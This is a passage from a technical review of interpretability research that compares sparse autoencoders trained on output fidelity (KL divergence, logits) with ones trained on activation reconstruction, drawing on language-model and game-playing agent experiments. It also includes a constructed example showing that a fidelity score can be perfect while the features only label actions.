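$$L = \mathrm{KL} + \lambda\text{-weighted sparsity} + \frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{k} \|\hat{x}^{(k)} - x^{(k)}\|^2,$$

where the sum runs over the $N$ later layers, $x^{(k)}$ is the original activation at layer $k$, and $\hat{x}^{(k)}$ is the activation there after splicing. Leaving out the SAE's own layer lets the SAE still drop whatever the later layers ignore.

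This version kept most of the gain. At layer 6 it added 0.124 nats, compared with 0.099 for KL alone, with slightly fewer active features, and its errors in the last few layers were about as small as the reconstruction-trained SAE's. It still reconstructed its own layer poorly, as one would expect from the loss. It also added a weight, $\beta$, that needs tuning. Braun and colleagues used 2.5 at layers 2 and 6 but 0.05 at layer 10. They acknowledge that the extra terms may reward features that matter to later activations but not to the output, which would bring back some of the problem they set out to solve.

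Training minimised the later-layer errors, so their small size is not independent evidence that this SAE uses the normal route. Stability across random seeds is better evidence, since no term in the loss rewards it. Two reconstruction-trained SAEs with different seeds learned similar features, and so did two SAEs trained with the later-layer terms. Two KL-only SAEs learned quite different features, even though changing the seed barely affected L0 or cross-entropy. Evidently, many dictionaries can produce nearly the same output and so get nearly the same score. This is less surprising given that KL penalises errors in most directions very little.

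More recent work has made the reconstruction-trained SAE look less stable too. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research for AI safety, reports that often fewer than half of an SAE's features recur when it is retrained with a different seed, and that rare or context-specific features vary most. Braun and colleagues matched each feature to its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary. Several features can share one match, so this method may overstate the agreement. Their three-way comparison still counts against KL-only training, but the reconstruction-trained baseline was less stable than it seemed in 2024.

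To measure interpretability, Braun and colleagues had one language model describe about 200 features from each SAE and another predict the features' activations from the descriptions. At similar L0, SAEs trained on reconstruction and SAEs trained on outputs (KL plus later-layer terms) did not score significantly differently at any of the three layers. When the two kinds of SAE did similar damage to the output, the output-trained features scored higher at layers 2 and 6, probably because those SAEs were about twice as sparse. Training on outputs can therefore give a sparser SAE for similar damage to the output, and sparser features may be easier to describe. The comparisons did not include the KL-only SAE, so they don't show whether its features are easier to describe.

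### Most of the gain from a short fine-tune

Karvonen got most of this gain by using a blend of KL and reconstruction error for only the last 25 million tokens, instead of training end-to-end from the start. The two terms can differ in size by a factor of 50 to 1,000 depending on the model and layer, so Karvonen rescales the KL term on every batch to match the reconstruction term. The learning rate starts low and falls to zero.

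This short fine-tune closed 20% to 50% of the cross-entropy gap. The main experiment used TopK SAEs with about 65,000 features on Gemma-2-2B, at four sparsity levels. Karvonen compared them with SAEs trained on the blended loss for all 500 million tokens. Karvonen calls this "end-to-end" training, but unlike Braun and colleagues' loss, the blended loss includes the reconstruction error at the SAE's own layer. With 40, 80 or 160 active features, the fine-tune matched or beat end-to-end training in about half the time. With 20, it did worse and had not finished converging. On Pythia-160M, with 80 active features from a dictionary of about 16,000, the fine-tune did slightly better than end-to-end training.

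If lower cross-entropy meant better features, the fine-tuned SAEs should also have done better on tests of the features. Karvonen checked this on SAEBench, a suite of tests for SAEs, by fine-tuning its existing Gemma-2-2B SAEs for 15 million tokens. The tests that moved most were these:

- **Sparse probing** measures how well single features detect known concepts.
- **RAVEL** measures whether editing features can change one fact about something and leave related facts alone, such as moving a city to another country without changing the language spoken there.
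- **Spurious correlation removal** measures whether deleting features can rid a classifier of a misleading cue.
- **Targeted probe perturbation** measures whether deleting a concept's features harms the classifier for that concept and spares the others.

Cross-entropy improved for both kinds of SAE in the experiment, but the feature tests did not agree:

| | ReLU SAEs | TopK SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | Sparse probing, RAVEL | Spurious correlation removal, targeted probe perturbation |
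| Fell | Spurious correlation removal, targeted probe perturbation | RAVEL, unlearning |

Scores on three of the tests moved in opposite directions for ReLU and TopK SAEs. The changes for TopK were smaller and less consistent. In the separate experiment with SAEs trained from scratch, fine-tuning slightly lowered the two scores that rise in the TopK column. These results would be hard to predict from the change in cross-entropy. Karvonen suggests that ReLU SAEs may have more room to change because they start with worse reconstructions and suffer from shrinkage, but that wouldn't explain why some of their scores fell.

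SAEs trained end to end from the start had cross-entropy close to that of the fine-tuned SAEs, but scored notably lower on RAVEL and on both deletion tests. They also showed more feature absorption, a fault in which a general feature fails to activate in some cases because a more specific one activates instead. Karvonen thinks these SAEs may have found fundamentally different features that happen to give a similar KL.

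The order of the data might also explain the gap. KL training needs whole sequences, so it can't shuffle activations from different texts together, and Karvonen suggests that this may have hurt the end-to-end SAEs. But the reconstruction-trained SAEs in this comparison used the same unshuffled data, so the lack of shuffling could explain the gap only if it harms KL training more. In a partial test, raising the batch size from 2 to 32 during fine-tuning changed the SAEBench scores very little. The scores also can't rule out another possibility Karvonen raises, that the end-to-end features are closer to what the model actually computes and score lower because they are harder to interpret.

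### Adapting the model to the SAE

In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Matthew Chen, Joshua Engels and Max Tegmark insert a trained SAE into a language model and freeze it. They then train small corrections to the model's own weights to minimize the KL divergence between its output and the original model's. The corrections use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which replaces a weight matrix $W$ with $W + AB$ and trains only the thin matrices $A$ and $B$, so there are few numbers to learn.

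They tested this on Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, and trained each correction on 15 million tokens. On a million held-out tokens, the gap in cross-entropy fell by 30% to 55%, leaving a gap of 0.01 to 0.17 nats. The percentage was highest for SAEs with few active features, for narrow dictionaries and for larger models, possibly because the gap was largest there to begin with. In these tests the corrections applied only to layers after the SAE, so they didn't change the activations entering it.

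This result is the clearest evidence here that the score can rise without any change in the features. The SAE's dictionary stayed the same, and each feature was active on the same inputs to the same degree, yet policy fidelity rose about as much as in Karvonen's fine-tuning. A fidelity score measures how well the SAE and the later layers work together, so adjusting either can raise it.

Chen and colleagues also trained plain TopK SAEs and KL-trained TopK SAEs from scratch, all with 64 active features, at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta. This tests the objective more directly than Braun and colleagues' comparison, because there is no L1 penalty and the SAEs are compared at equal numbers of training tokens. On Gemma-2-2B, after 2 billion tokens, the KL-trained SAE reached a cross-entropy of 2.57 and the plain one about 2.60. On Llama-3.2-1B, the KL-trained SAE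 reached 2.67 after 4 billion tokens, while the plain one stayed above 2.73. The extra compute used in KL training doesn't account for the difference, since on Gemma-2-2B the KL-trained SAE reached 2.60 in 37 hours and the plain one took 59.

Adapting the model was much faster still. On Gemma-2-2B, a plain SAE with an adapted model took 12 hours to match what the KL-trained SAE reached after 243. On Llama-3.2-1B, though, the KL-trained SAE finished at 2.67, lower than the adapted model's 2.70. Chen and colleagues didn't tune the learning rate, and they warn that their KL-trained SAEs may not have converged even after a week of training.

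Adapting the model improved its average loss but made the loss worse on 37% of tokens. Most of the improvement came from small gains on many other tokens. Gemma-2-2B scored 49.3% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge. Splicing in an SAE lowered the score to 44.2%, and adapting the model raised it only to 45.8%.

Adaptation brought the model's activations after the SAE slightly closer to the original model's, so, unlike KL-only SAEs, the adapted model didn't seem to reach its outputs through a different computation. Correcting only the first layer after the SAE gave 88% of the benefit of correcting all the later layers, so the repair seems to happen early and to be fairly simple.

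Some SAEBench scores rose as well. With corrections on every layer, including those before the SAE, the best score for spurious correlation removal rose from 0.448 to 0.526, and for targeted probe perturbation from 0.372 to 0.412. Sparse probing with one feature rose from 0.732 to 0.760. A language model's ratings of the features' interpretability barely changed, from 0.832 to 0.830. The dictionary was frozen here too, but the activations entering it had changed. So even a better score on a feature test can come from changing the network under study, which is a drawback if the aim is to understand the original network. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some uses will not allow the network to be changed.

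### The same error, repaired several ways

Karvonen tried several methods of reducing error, including fine-tuning the SAE and adapting the model, on a TopK SAE with 80 active features at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Each method helped on its own, but combining them added very little. If they corrected different errors, the combination should have helped more. Karvonen concludes that reconstruction-trained SAEs share a common source of error that is easy to correct.

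The smallest repairs give the best clues to what this error is like. One was a small linear layer placed after the SAE, which turns the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ into $\hat{x} + UV\hat{x}$, where $U$ and $V$ are thin matrices. Since $\hat{x} = W_{dec} f(x) + b_{dec}$, this amounts to replacing the decoder:

$$\hat{x}' = (I + UV)\,W_{dec}\, f(x) + (I + UV)\, b_{dec}.$$

The feature values $f(x)$ don't change, so every feature is active on the same inputs as before. One shared linear map shifts all the directions the features write. This repair gave about 60% of the improvement from fine-tuning the whole SAE. A test that depends only on when features are active, such as sparse probing, would give the same score before and after the repair.

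An even smaller repair limited the change in each of the SAE's own weight matrices to rank 2. The decoder's correction therefore always lies in the same plane of activation space, whichever features are active. Such a small change could hardly amount to a new dictionary, but it still produced more than half of the full gain.

So more than half of the fine-tuning gain is available without new features. The result doesn't show what the error is, but shrinkage from the L1 penalty can't be the cause, because these experiments used a TopK SAE. The remaining 40% or so might involve changes to the features, and the SAEBench results suggest that full fine-tuning does change them somewhat. An SAE trained on outputs from the start may also have different features from a repaired one, since Braun and colleagues found that KL-only and reconstruction-trained features were often quite dissimilar. The gain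 in score is therefore a poor guide to how much the features changed.

An experiment from October 2026 gives a stranger example. Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeSAE*, train a single SAE across layers 3 to 11 of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. For each token, the method picks the layer whose activation most affects the prediction, then trains a TopK SAE to reconstruct the chosen activations. With 64 active features, splicing it in *lowered* cross-entropy by 0.20 nats. That gives a loss recovered of 1.03, better than perfect. (Picking the layer requires a target token. Using the model's own top prediction instead of the correct token gave almost the same result, so the SAE isn't just seeing the answer.)

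The same SAE was unfaithful by KL divergence, which was 495 in the paper's units, against 109 for an ordinary TopK SAE. Zeng and colleagues then froze the encoder and trained only the decoder on reconstruction and KL together. The spliced model's KL from the original fell about fivefold, to 98, but the model apparently got worse on cross-entropy. The change in cross-entropy went from −0.20 to +0.07, and loss recovered fell to 0.99.

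KL is a better guide to fidelity here than cross-entropy, which improves when the spliced model predicts text better than the original, even though the two models then behave differently. The encoder was frozen, so the fivefold drop in KL again involved no change in when each feature was active.

### KL-trained SAEs with more data

The remaining comparison is of the features themselves. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) compress a language model's activations into a few active concepts. They train a second language model to predict text, and later to answer questions about the first model, from those concepts alone. The concepts stopped improving after a certain amount of training. To find out why, the researchers trained ordinary SAEs and two kinds of KL-trained SAE on the same data as baselines.

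The SAEs read layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, had 32,768 features with 16 or 50 active at a time, and trained on up to 144 million tokens of web text. One KL-trained kind was trained to match the model's predictions at the tokens where the SAE was active, and the other to match its predictions over the next 16 tokens. Huang and colleagues then measured two things that were not in any of the losses. They measured how well a language model could predict a feature's activations from a written description of it, averaged over 400 features. They also checked, for each of a range of facts about a user, such as marital status, whether the dictionary had a single feature that could identify it.

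Both kinds of KL-trained SAE levelled off at around 72 million tokens, and they got worse on the user facts with more data. Raising the number of active features from 16 to 50 helped the reconstruction-trained SAEs substantially and the KL-trained ones less. With 50 active features and enough data, the reconstruction-trained SAEs also overtook the paper's own system, which had done better with less data.

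Huang and colleagues suggest that matching outputs may be too easy a task. Once an SAE has captured what it needs for the next few predictions, the loss provides little further training signal, whereas a reconstruction loss still penalises every missing detail. A fact like the user's marital status may have almost no effect on the next token of ordinary web text, so an SAE trained on KL can drop it with little increase in its loss.

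Dead features, which never activate, could also be part of the explanation. Without a loss term to revive dead concepts, nearly a third of the concepts in the paper's own system died during a 72-million-token run, and the system's score on the user facts fell with more data.

These results look worse for KL training than Braun and colleagues' interpretability scores did, but the SAE they scored, unlike these baselines, was also trained to match the activations at later layers. Adding an activation term doesn't reliably fix the problem, however, because Karvonen's end-to-end SAEs had one throughout training and still did worse on several feature tests.

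## What happens in networks that choose actions?

There is much less evidence for agents. No published study seems to have trained one SAE on an agent's action distribution and another on reconstruction, then compared the two. Researchers nearly always train SAEs for agents on activations alone. Jin and colleagues and Grant and colleagues did this for robot models, as did *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026). *Chessformer* (2026) trained a close relative of the SAE the same way on a chess-playing network.

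Two studies come closer to testing this. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* adds a loss term for predicting the agent's logits, but doesn't compare the result with an SAE trained without that term. *A framework for the emergence and analysis of language* (2023) uses an SAE to compress a maze-solver's table of action values into a message for a second agent, not to decompose a network's activations.

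The closest thing to a controlled test is Xiao and Wilson's October 2026 study. They trained SAEs on the logits of game-playing networks and scored them on how well they reproduced those logits. In the ideal case, an SAE trained this way would score at least as well as any other SAE of its kind, but on average these scored worse than the SAEs they were compared with.

### Two descriptions of one decision

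The last step of these networks multiplies the final hidden activation $h$ by a matrix to get the logits. Xiao and Wilson drop the actions that are illegal in the current state and centre the remaining logits, which gives $\ell = W_c h + c$. They then split the matrix into three parts with a singular value decomposition:

$$W_c = U \Sigma V^{\top}$$

Here $V^{\top}$ measures the activation along a set of perpendicular directions, $\Sigma$ multiplies each measurement by its own gain $\sigma_j$, and $U$ turns the results into logits. Leaving out $\Sigma$ gives a second description of the same state. With $\mu$ for the average activation, and ignoring a constant, the two are:

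$$\text{centred logits: } U\Sigma V^{\top}(h-\mu) \qquad\qquad \text{gain-free coordinates: } UV^{\top}(h-\mu)$$

The two descriptions contain the same information about the decision, because multiplying or dividing by the gains converts one into the other. Both omit directions with no gain, which can't affect the decision. Xiao and Wilson call the version without the gains "readout-canonicalized decision-space" coordinates, or RC-DS.

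The difference is in how squared error weights mistakes, as in the earlier two-direction example. With gains of 100 and 1, training an SAE on logits penalizes a mistake along the first direction 10,000 times as much as an equal mistake along the second, while training it in gain-free coordinates penalizes both equally.

The logit-trained SAE is a simple kind of policy-trained SAE. The gain-free SAE is similar to a reconstruction-trained SAE, except that it never receives the parts of the activation that can't affect the output.

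This set-up differs from the language-model studies in ways that limit how far its results apply to them. Braun and colleagues trained on KL divergence, which, unlike squared logit error, gives almost no weight to actions that the agent rarely takes, so one SAE could score better than another on one measure and worse on the other. The SAE here also sits at the end of the network, so no later layers could amplify its errors or reach the right output by another route. Its encoder takes the logits themselves as input, whereas the encoder of an end-to-end SAE takes ordinary activations.

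### The game results

The two games come from OpenSpiel, a library of games for AI research. They are bargaining, a negotiation with hidden information, and seven-card Goofspiel, in which players bid for prize cards. Xiao and Wilson tested three policies per game. Each policy was a small network with two hidden layers of 128 units, trained against an opponent that chose moves at random. The SAEs had 192 features, with eight active at a time. Their training took 15 passes over the data in bargaining and 125 in Goofspiel.

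The scores are the explained variance of the centred logits on separate episodes, after converting the gain-free reconstructions back into logits:

| Game | Trained on logits | Trained gain-free | Difference for each policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 0.8802 | 0.9144 | +0.037, +0.020, +0.046 |
| Goofspiel | 0.7654 | 0.8637 | −0.005, +0.109, +0.191 |

The SAEs trained without the gains left less variance unexplained than those trained with them, by 29% in bargaining and 42% in Goofspiel. SAEs trained with the square roots of the gains scored in between in both games.

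Three policies per game is a very small sample, and the results vary so much across the Goofspiel policies that the average doesn't describe any of them well. On one policy, the logit-trained SAE did slightly better. Xiao and Wilson had also inspected the bargaining policies while developing their method, so only Goofspiel tests it on policies they hadn't already inspected.

Still, five of the six policies went against the SAE that trained on the scored quantity. There are at least three possible reasons.

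The simplest explanation is that training was too short, which may have left the optimiser's shortfall $\eta$ larger than the advantage of having the right target.

In bargaining, the loss also included a penalty on features that point in similar directions, so the "logit-trained" SAE wasn't minimising logit error alone.

The third reason is that the inequality compares SAEs of the same kind, and these two may not be. The conversion between the two coordinate systems depends on which actions are legal, and that changes from state to state. A single gain-free SAE therefore becomes a different SAE for each set of legal actions when expressed in logits, and in general no single logit-trained SAE can copy it. If the two SAEs aren't of the same kind, the gain-free SAE might do better even with perfect training.

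The published results don't separate these explanations, but one control shows how much the coordinates mattered. Xiao and Wilson gave an SAE logits as input and changed only its loss, weighting the errors as if they were gain-free. It explained 0.5607 of the logit variance in bargaining and 0.2384 in Goofspiel, which is 0.35 and 0.63 less than the gain-free SAEs explained. The losses were essentially the same, so the gap must come mostly from the coordinates in which the SAE encodes and decodes. Since coordinates can change the score this much, a difference of 0.03 or 0.10 between two training targets could easily come from how training went.

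### More training closes a gap

Xiao and Wilson extended training for some SAEs on a language model, but not for the game SAEs. They restricted the output of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model from Alibaba, to six words naming emotions, which turns the model into something like an agent with six actions. The SAEs had 64 features with four active. After 60 passes over the data, the gain-free SAEs led by 0.0198 in logit explained variance (0.6264 against 0.6066). After 1,000 passes, their lead had shrunk to 0.0016 (0.9655 against 0.9639).

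The lead shrank by more than nine-tenths, and it might have shrunk further. None of these runs met the study's rule for a stable loss, which required changes below 1% at three checks in a row.

A follow-up used an improved training procedure, tuned the learning rate separately for each method and scored the SAEs on 360 new prompts. It also included Qwen3-0.6B, with the learning rates chosen for Qwen2.5. With four active features, the two methods were practically tied. The gain-free SAEs led by 0.0006 on one model and 0.0001 on the other, and both uncertainty intervals included zero. With one or two active features, the logit-trained SAEs led on both models, by 0.003 to 0.007.

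So better training restored the ranking that the inequality predicts, at least where few features could be active. In Karvonen's results on Gemma-2-2B, the advantage of output training similarly disappeared at the highest number of active features.

These results make short training a plausible explanation for the games, but they don't confirm it. The six-word output had nearly equal gains, with the largest only 1.4 times the smallest, so the two training targets were already almost the same. The set of allowed outputs was also fixed, which mostly removes the problem of comparing different kinds of SAE.

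### Full vocabularies

The expected pattern was much clearer when Xiao and Wilson kept the models' whole vocabularies. They tested 18 settings, combining three language models, three sets of texts (short messages labelled by emotion, news stories and film reviews), and either 8 or 32 active features out of 1,024. They averaged the results for each setting over three training seeds.

The logit-trained SAEs explained more logit variance than the gain-free SAEs in 17 of the 18 settings. In the other setting, the gain-free SAEs led by only 0.0006, and the sign of the difference varied across the three seeds. The gain-free SAEs explained more gain-free variance in all 18 settings.

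The average leads for each model were:

| Model | Largest gain ÷ smallest | Lead of logit-trained SAEs on logits | Lead of gain-free SAEs on gain-free coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 14.4 | 0.003 | 0.009 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 22.6 | 0.006 | 0.022 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 79.4 | 0.027 | 0.057 |

Both leads grow as the gains become more unequal, as expected from the earlier example with two directions. But three models are too few to establish a trend, and the size of the leads also depends on how much the activations vary along each direction.

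The largest effect was on SmolLM2 with the emotion texts and eight active features. Switching from logit training to gain-free training raised gain-free explained variance from 0.543 to 0.640 and lowered logit explained variance from 0.413 to 0.394. The two metrics therefore rank the SAEs in opposite order, with a much wider gap on gain-free explained variance.

These models have far more possible tokens than hidden dimensions, and every direction in the final activation affects the output to some degree. The gain-free coordinates are therefore a rotation of the ordinary activation, which leaves squared distances unchanged.

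First, the experiment also compares policy training with ordinary reconstruction training, because Xiao and Wilson trained SAEs on the unrotated activations too. In their published scores, the logit-trained SAEs score higher than the ordinary ones on logit variance in all 18 settings and lower on gain-free variance in 16. Both exceptions are on Qwen3, the model with the most equal gains. Each kind of SAE therefore does better on the measure it was trained on in almost every setting, as the inequality predicts.

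Second, the comparison gives a rough idea of how much the training procedure alone can change a score. The gain-free SAEs and the ordinary ones were solving the same problem in rotated coordinates, from matching starting points, so in theory they should score the same. But the gain-free SAEs explained more of the logit variance, by an average of 0.005 to 0.009 depending on the model. Xiao and Wilson point to Adam, the optimiser, which adjusts its steps separately for each coordinate and so can behave differently after a rotation, although they didn't test this on its own. On Qwen3 the difference was 0.007, twice the logit-trained SAEs' lead over the gain-free ones. A policy-fidelity gain of that size could therefore come from an arbitrary choice of axes.

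(The label tests described below were the study's main purpose here. Xiao and Wilson decided to emphasise the reconstruction scores after seeing the results, and used a fixed number of training steps throughout.)

### Recovering known features

None of these scores can show whether an SAE found the right features, because nobody knows what the right features are in a real network. So Xiao and Wilson made artificial data with known features. They used 16 random unit vectors in an eight-dimensional space as the true features, and built each example by adding two of them with positive weights. After training, they paired each learned direction with a true one and averaged the cosine similarities, so a score of 1 means perfect recovery.

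The first test used features built in gain-free coordinates, then applied increasingly unequal gains. With equal gains, the logit-trained and gain-free SAEs both scored 0.913. When the largest gain was 100 times the smallest, the logit-trained SAEs fell to 0.506. The gain-free SAEs stayed at 0.913 because undoing the gains gave them the same inputs every time. Adding a little noise before applying the gains left the difference at about 0.40. The logit-trained SAEs learned worse features even though they had the same information as the gain-free SAEs.

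This might look like a strong argument against training on outputs. But the test built the features in the coordinates that favoured one side. When Xiao and Wilson built them in the logits instead, with the gains still differing by a factor of 100, the result reversed:

| Where the true features combine | Trained on logits | Trained gain-free |
|---|---|---|
| Gain-free coordinates | 0.503 | 0.836 |
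| Logits | 0.836 | 0.482 |

(The two scores of 0.836 are equal by construction, because in both cases the SAE trains on the original data with no distortion.)

Neither training target is better in general. An SAE does best when it trains in the coordinates where the true features add up simply. To choose between them for a real agent, we would have to know whether its features combine in the hidden activation or in the preferences over actions that the activation produces, and we can't learn that from a score for reproducing the logits.

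Other details of the data mattered too. Xiao and Wilson also ran a test with the features built in gain-free coordinates, varying how similar the true features were, how many were active and the learning rate. When gains differed by a factor of 100, gain-free training did better in 10 of 12 settings.

The better training target may be predictable from the training data. Xiao and Wilson fitted a formula that used only the geometry of the training inputs and the number of active features, without access to the true features. They fixed the formula before testing it on 12 new artificial settings with three seeds each. In all 36 cases, it correctly predicted which of the two training targets would lead to better detection of when each true feature was active. However, whitening the data, which evens out the variances and removes correlations, beat gain-free training in 34 of the 36. A similar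 formula for predicting which SAEs would better detect text labels in real language models did worse than assuming no difference.

In a separate set of runs, changing only the loss closed 43% of the gap between ordinary logit training and full gain-free training. These runs used features built in gain-free coordinates and gains that differed by a factor of 100. Ordinary logit training scored 0.484, an SAE that read the logits but had a gain-free loss scored 0.628, and full gain-free training scored 0.818. Using the gain-free loss and also removing the gains before the encoder and restoring them after the decoder closed the whole gap.

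This complicates the earlier account of policy training as reconstruction training with different error weights, because the scale of the encoder's inputs also matters. A standard end-to-end SAE at this layer would read unscaled activations and have a loss that includes the gains. Xiao and Wilson tested the opposite combination but not this one, so their results for logit-trained SAEs may not apply to it.

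### Detecting labels

Xiao and Wilson also tested the features of the SAEs from the full-vocabulary experiment. For each label, such as a news topic, they used 600 texts to pick the single feature that best detected it. They then measured how well that feature detected the label in 1,200 other texts, using AUROC, a score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Neither training method was fairly consistently better at detecting labels, which suggests that better reconstruction of either kind doesn't reliably mean more useful features. The gain-free SAEs did better in 11 of the 18 settings and the logit-trained ones in seven. On the two models that hadn't been used to develop the method, eight of the 12 differences were smaller than 0.01, and the other four split evenly. The largest reconstruction effect was in SmolLM2 on emotion texts with eight active features, where the logit-trained SAEs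 scored 0.514 on detection and the gain-free ones 0.515. Both scores are barely above chance, as were many others on emotions and film reviews, so small differences there mean little.

Both methods scored lower than a baseline with no SAE. For this baseline, Xiao and Wilson ran the same selection on the raw coordinates of the activation, measured along the directions in $V$. The best raw coordinate beat the average gain-free SAE in all 18 settings, by between 0.0002 and 0.18. On news topics with Qwen2.5, for example, a raw coordinate scored 0.849, while gain-free SAEs scored 0.705 with eight active features and 0.827 with 32. In their published scores, the best raw coordinate also beat the logit-trained SAEs.

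Training did improve the SAEs, since untrained SAEs with 32 active features scored only about 0.64 on the same news topics. But it didn't produce better single-feature detectors than the ones already in the network.

An earlier study, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), found much the same when it trained TopK SAEs on an agent that solves box-pushing puzzles. The network's hidden state has 32 numbers, or channels, for each square of the board. When used to detect the agent's actions, SAE features scored on average 5.9% lower than single channels on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. Every interpretable feature the SAEs found was already present in a single channel. SAEs are usually trained to undo superposition, so one adds little to a network whose channels are already readable, whatever the training target.

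### Steering

Researchers can also test features by steering, which means using them to change what a network does. Xiao and Wilson tried to raise the probability that Qwen2.5 assigned to a chosen word from its six emotion words, while keeping the KL divergence from the original output within a fixed limit. They calculated the best possible change for each example, then compared the SAE's features with one fixed direction optimised for the task and with features from eight random dictionaries as controls.

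Gain-free SAEs passed this test. Their features beat the strongest control by 7.7% of the best possible improvement, with an interval from 4.4% to 11.2% over five seeds. But this doesn't show that removing the gains caused the improvement. When the SAEs trained for longer and had no fixed features, the gain-free ones steered 4.1% worse than the logit-trained ones, with an interval from 10.7% worse to 0.8% better.

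In that longer run, the SAEs trained on ordinary activations had the lowest logit explained variance, about 0.80 against 0.96 for the other two kinds. But they had the largest margin over their own controls, at 8.4%, compared with 7.1% for the logit-trained SAEs and 0.2% for the gain-free ones. The margins aren't exactly comparable, because each kind of SAE had its own random controls and the SAEs trained on ordinary activations had many more parameters. Even so, the ranking doesn't support using the logit score as a guide to steering.

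Steering didn't carry over to free writing either. In two experiments on making Qwen2.5's text more positive or negative, the learned features had no clear advantage over random ones.

In the games, Xiao and Wilson combined several feature directions instead of using one at a time. For bargaining, the combination was almost the same as directly raising the logit of the target action, which doesn't require an SAE. A stricter version used only features that were naturally active in the current state. The best of these beat the strongest control by 2.4% of the possible improvement, short of the 5% threshold the researchers had set in advance.

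For Goofspiel, they combined two feature directions to make the agent bid more for certain prize cards. All three kinds of SAE did worse than random dictionaries:

| SAE trained on | Logit variance explained | Increase in bid | Best of eight random dictionaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain-free coordinates | 0.864 | 0.032 | 0.052 |
| Square-root gains | 0.818 | 0.061 | 0.069 |
| Centred logits | 0.765 | 0.054 | 0.095 |

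The best of eight random attempts is a hard control to beat, and these results are averages over only three policies. But the SAE that reproduced the agent's logits most accurately had the smallest effect on the agent's bids.

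## Can an SAE score well without useful features?

It's easy to build a more extreme case than Goofspiel by hand, in which an SAE gets a perfect policy-fidelity score with features that only indicate which action the agent is about to take.

### One feature per action

Suppose an agent in a maze can move up, down, left or right. In every state, it gives one action a probability of 0.85 and each of the others 0.05. It may go left to avoid a wall, reach a key or escape an enemy, but its action probabilities are the same in all three cases.

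The agent's linear last layer multiplies the activation $x$ by a matrix to get the logits. The difference between two logits is the log of the ratio of their actions' probabilities. The favoured action has probability 0.85 and the other three have 0.05 each, so its logit must be $\ln(0.85/0.05) = \ln 17 \approx 2.83$ higher than theirs. Subtracting the mean gives a centred logit of 2.125 for the favoured action and −0.708 for each of the others.

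Now put an SAE with four features, one per action, just before this layer.

- **Encoder:** copy the weights that turn $x$ into centred logits. Each feature's value before the ReLU is then the centred logit of its action. The ReLU sets the three negative values to zero, which leaves one active feature with a value of 2.125.
- **Decoder:** pick any one state in which the agent favours left, and call its activation $x_{left}$. Use $x_{left}/2.125$ as the direction for the "left" feature, and do the same for the other actions.

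Whenever the "left" feature is active, the reconstruction is

$$\hat{x} = 2.125 \times \frac{x_{left}}{2.125} = x_{left}.$$

The SAE therefore replaces the activation in every left-going state with the activation from one stored left-going state. The output layer turns this into exactly the original policy, so the KL divergence is zero. L0 is one, and the other measures are also perfect. The spliced agent behaves just like the original over whole episodes, because its action probabilities are the same in every state.

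If the four actions are equally common, an SAE that gives the same reconstruction in every state has a KL divergence of at least 0.80, so four action labels are enough to lower the score from 0.80 to zero.

These features show which way the agent will go but not why. We could have learned the direction from the policy without an SAE.

They would also pass two common tests of features. The description "active when the agent goes left" predicts the first feature perfectly, so that feature would get the highest score for interpretability. Steering would work too, since switching off "left" and setting "right" to 2.125 makes the agent go right 85% of the time. Xiao and Wilson's bargaining experiment found something similar: the best combination of features did almost the same thing as raising the target action's logit directly. The features would fail a test of whether the SAE can detect the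 key or the enemy, except where the chosen action happens to reveal it.

A larger dictionary doesn't remove the problem. Suppose an SAE has 4,000 features, a thousand for each action, and only one is active at a time. The thousand "left" features could divide the left-going states by reason, with some for walls and others for keys, or at random. The policy would be the same either way. If the active feature's value also varied by 1% from state to state, the KL divergence would be only about 0.00005. Policy training doesn't reward the meaningful division over the random one, though it might still find it.

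### Richer outputs and earlier layers

The example is unusually easy because the policy only ever takes four forms. If the probabilities can vary freely, one active feature is no longer enough, but three are. For each of the first three actions, two features can represent the difference between its logit and the fourth action's, one when the difference is positive and the other when it is negative. At most one of each pair is active, so six features with at most three active can reproduce any policy over four actions exactly. With $A$ actions, the same method needs $2(A-1)$ features, with at most $A-1$ active. The output layer must be able to change all the logits independently. Many of the SAEs in this literature have dozens of active features, easily enough for an agent with a dozen actions. The features would still only describe preferences between actions, such as how strongly the agent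 prefers left to down.

This doesn't work for language models. In the three models whose full vocabularies Xiao and Wilson studied, every direction in the final activation affects the output to some degree, so matching the output exactly for every possible activation requires the whole vector. An approximate version is still possible, because KL depends mostly on the few tokens that are likely to come next. Features that each promote one word or a group of related words could reproduce much of the policy.

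Features like this exist even in SAEs trained on reconstruction. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) sampled 100 features per layer from the public SAEs for two Gemma 2 models. They projected each feature's direction onto the vocabulary to see which tokens it should promote. Then they checked whether those tokens matched the text that activates the feature, and whether strengthening the feature made the model more likely to produce them. In the first half of the layers, the tokens tended to match the text, but strengthening the feature made them almost no more likely. In the last third, this reversed. For example, one feature in layer 22 makes the model write about hair, but the text that activates it most strongly isn't about hair.

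Such features can be useful for steering. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, keeping only features with a clear effect on their own tokens raised a steering score from 0.293 to 0.546. But a feature that represents the output may work well for changing what the model writes while doing little to explain why the model wrote it.

In earlier layers, it is harder for the encoder to recognise the action, because it has only one matrix and a ReLU, and the network may not have computed the action yet. The decoder can still use stored activations, at least in a simple feed-forward network, because the remaining layers will turn a stored left-going activation into the left-going policy.

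Suppose the agent goes left when exactly one of two doors is open, and an early layer represents each door separately. No single feature can recognise "go left" at that layer, so the SAE needs two features, one for "first door open, second shut" and one for the reverse, both writing the same stored activation. These features partly explain why the agent goes left, so moving the SAE to an earlier layer can force it to use more informative features.

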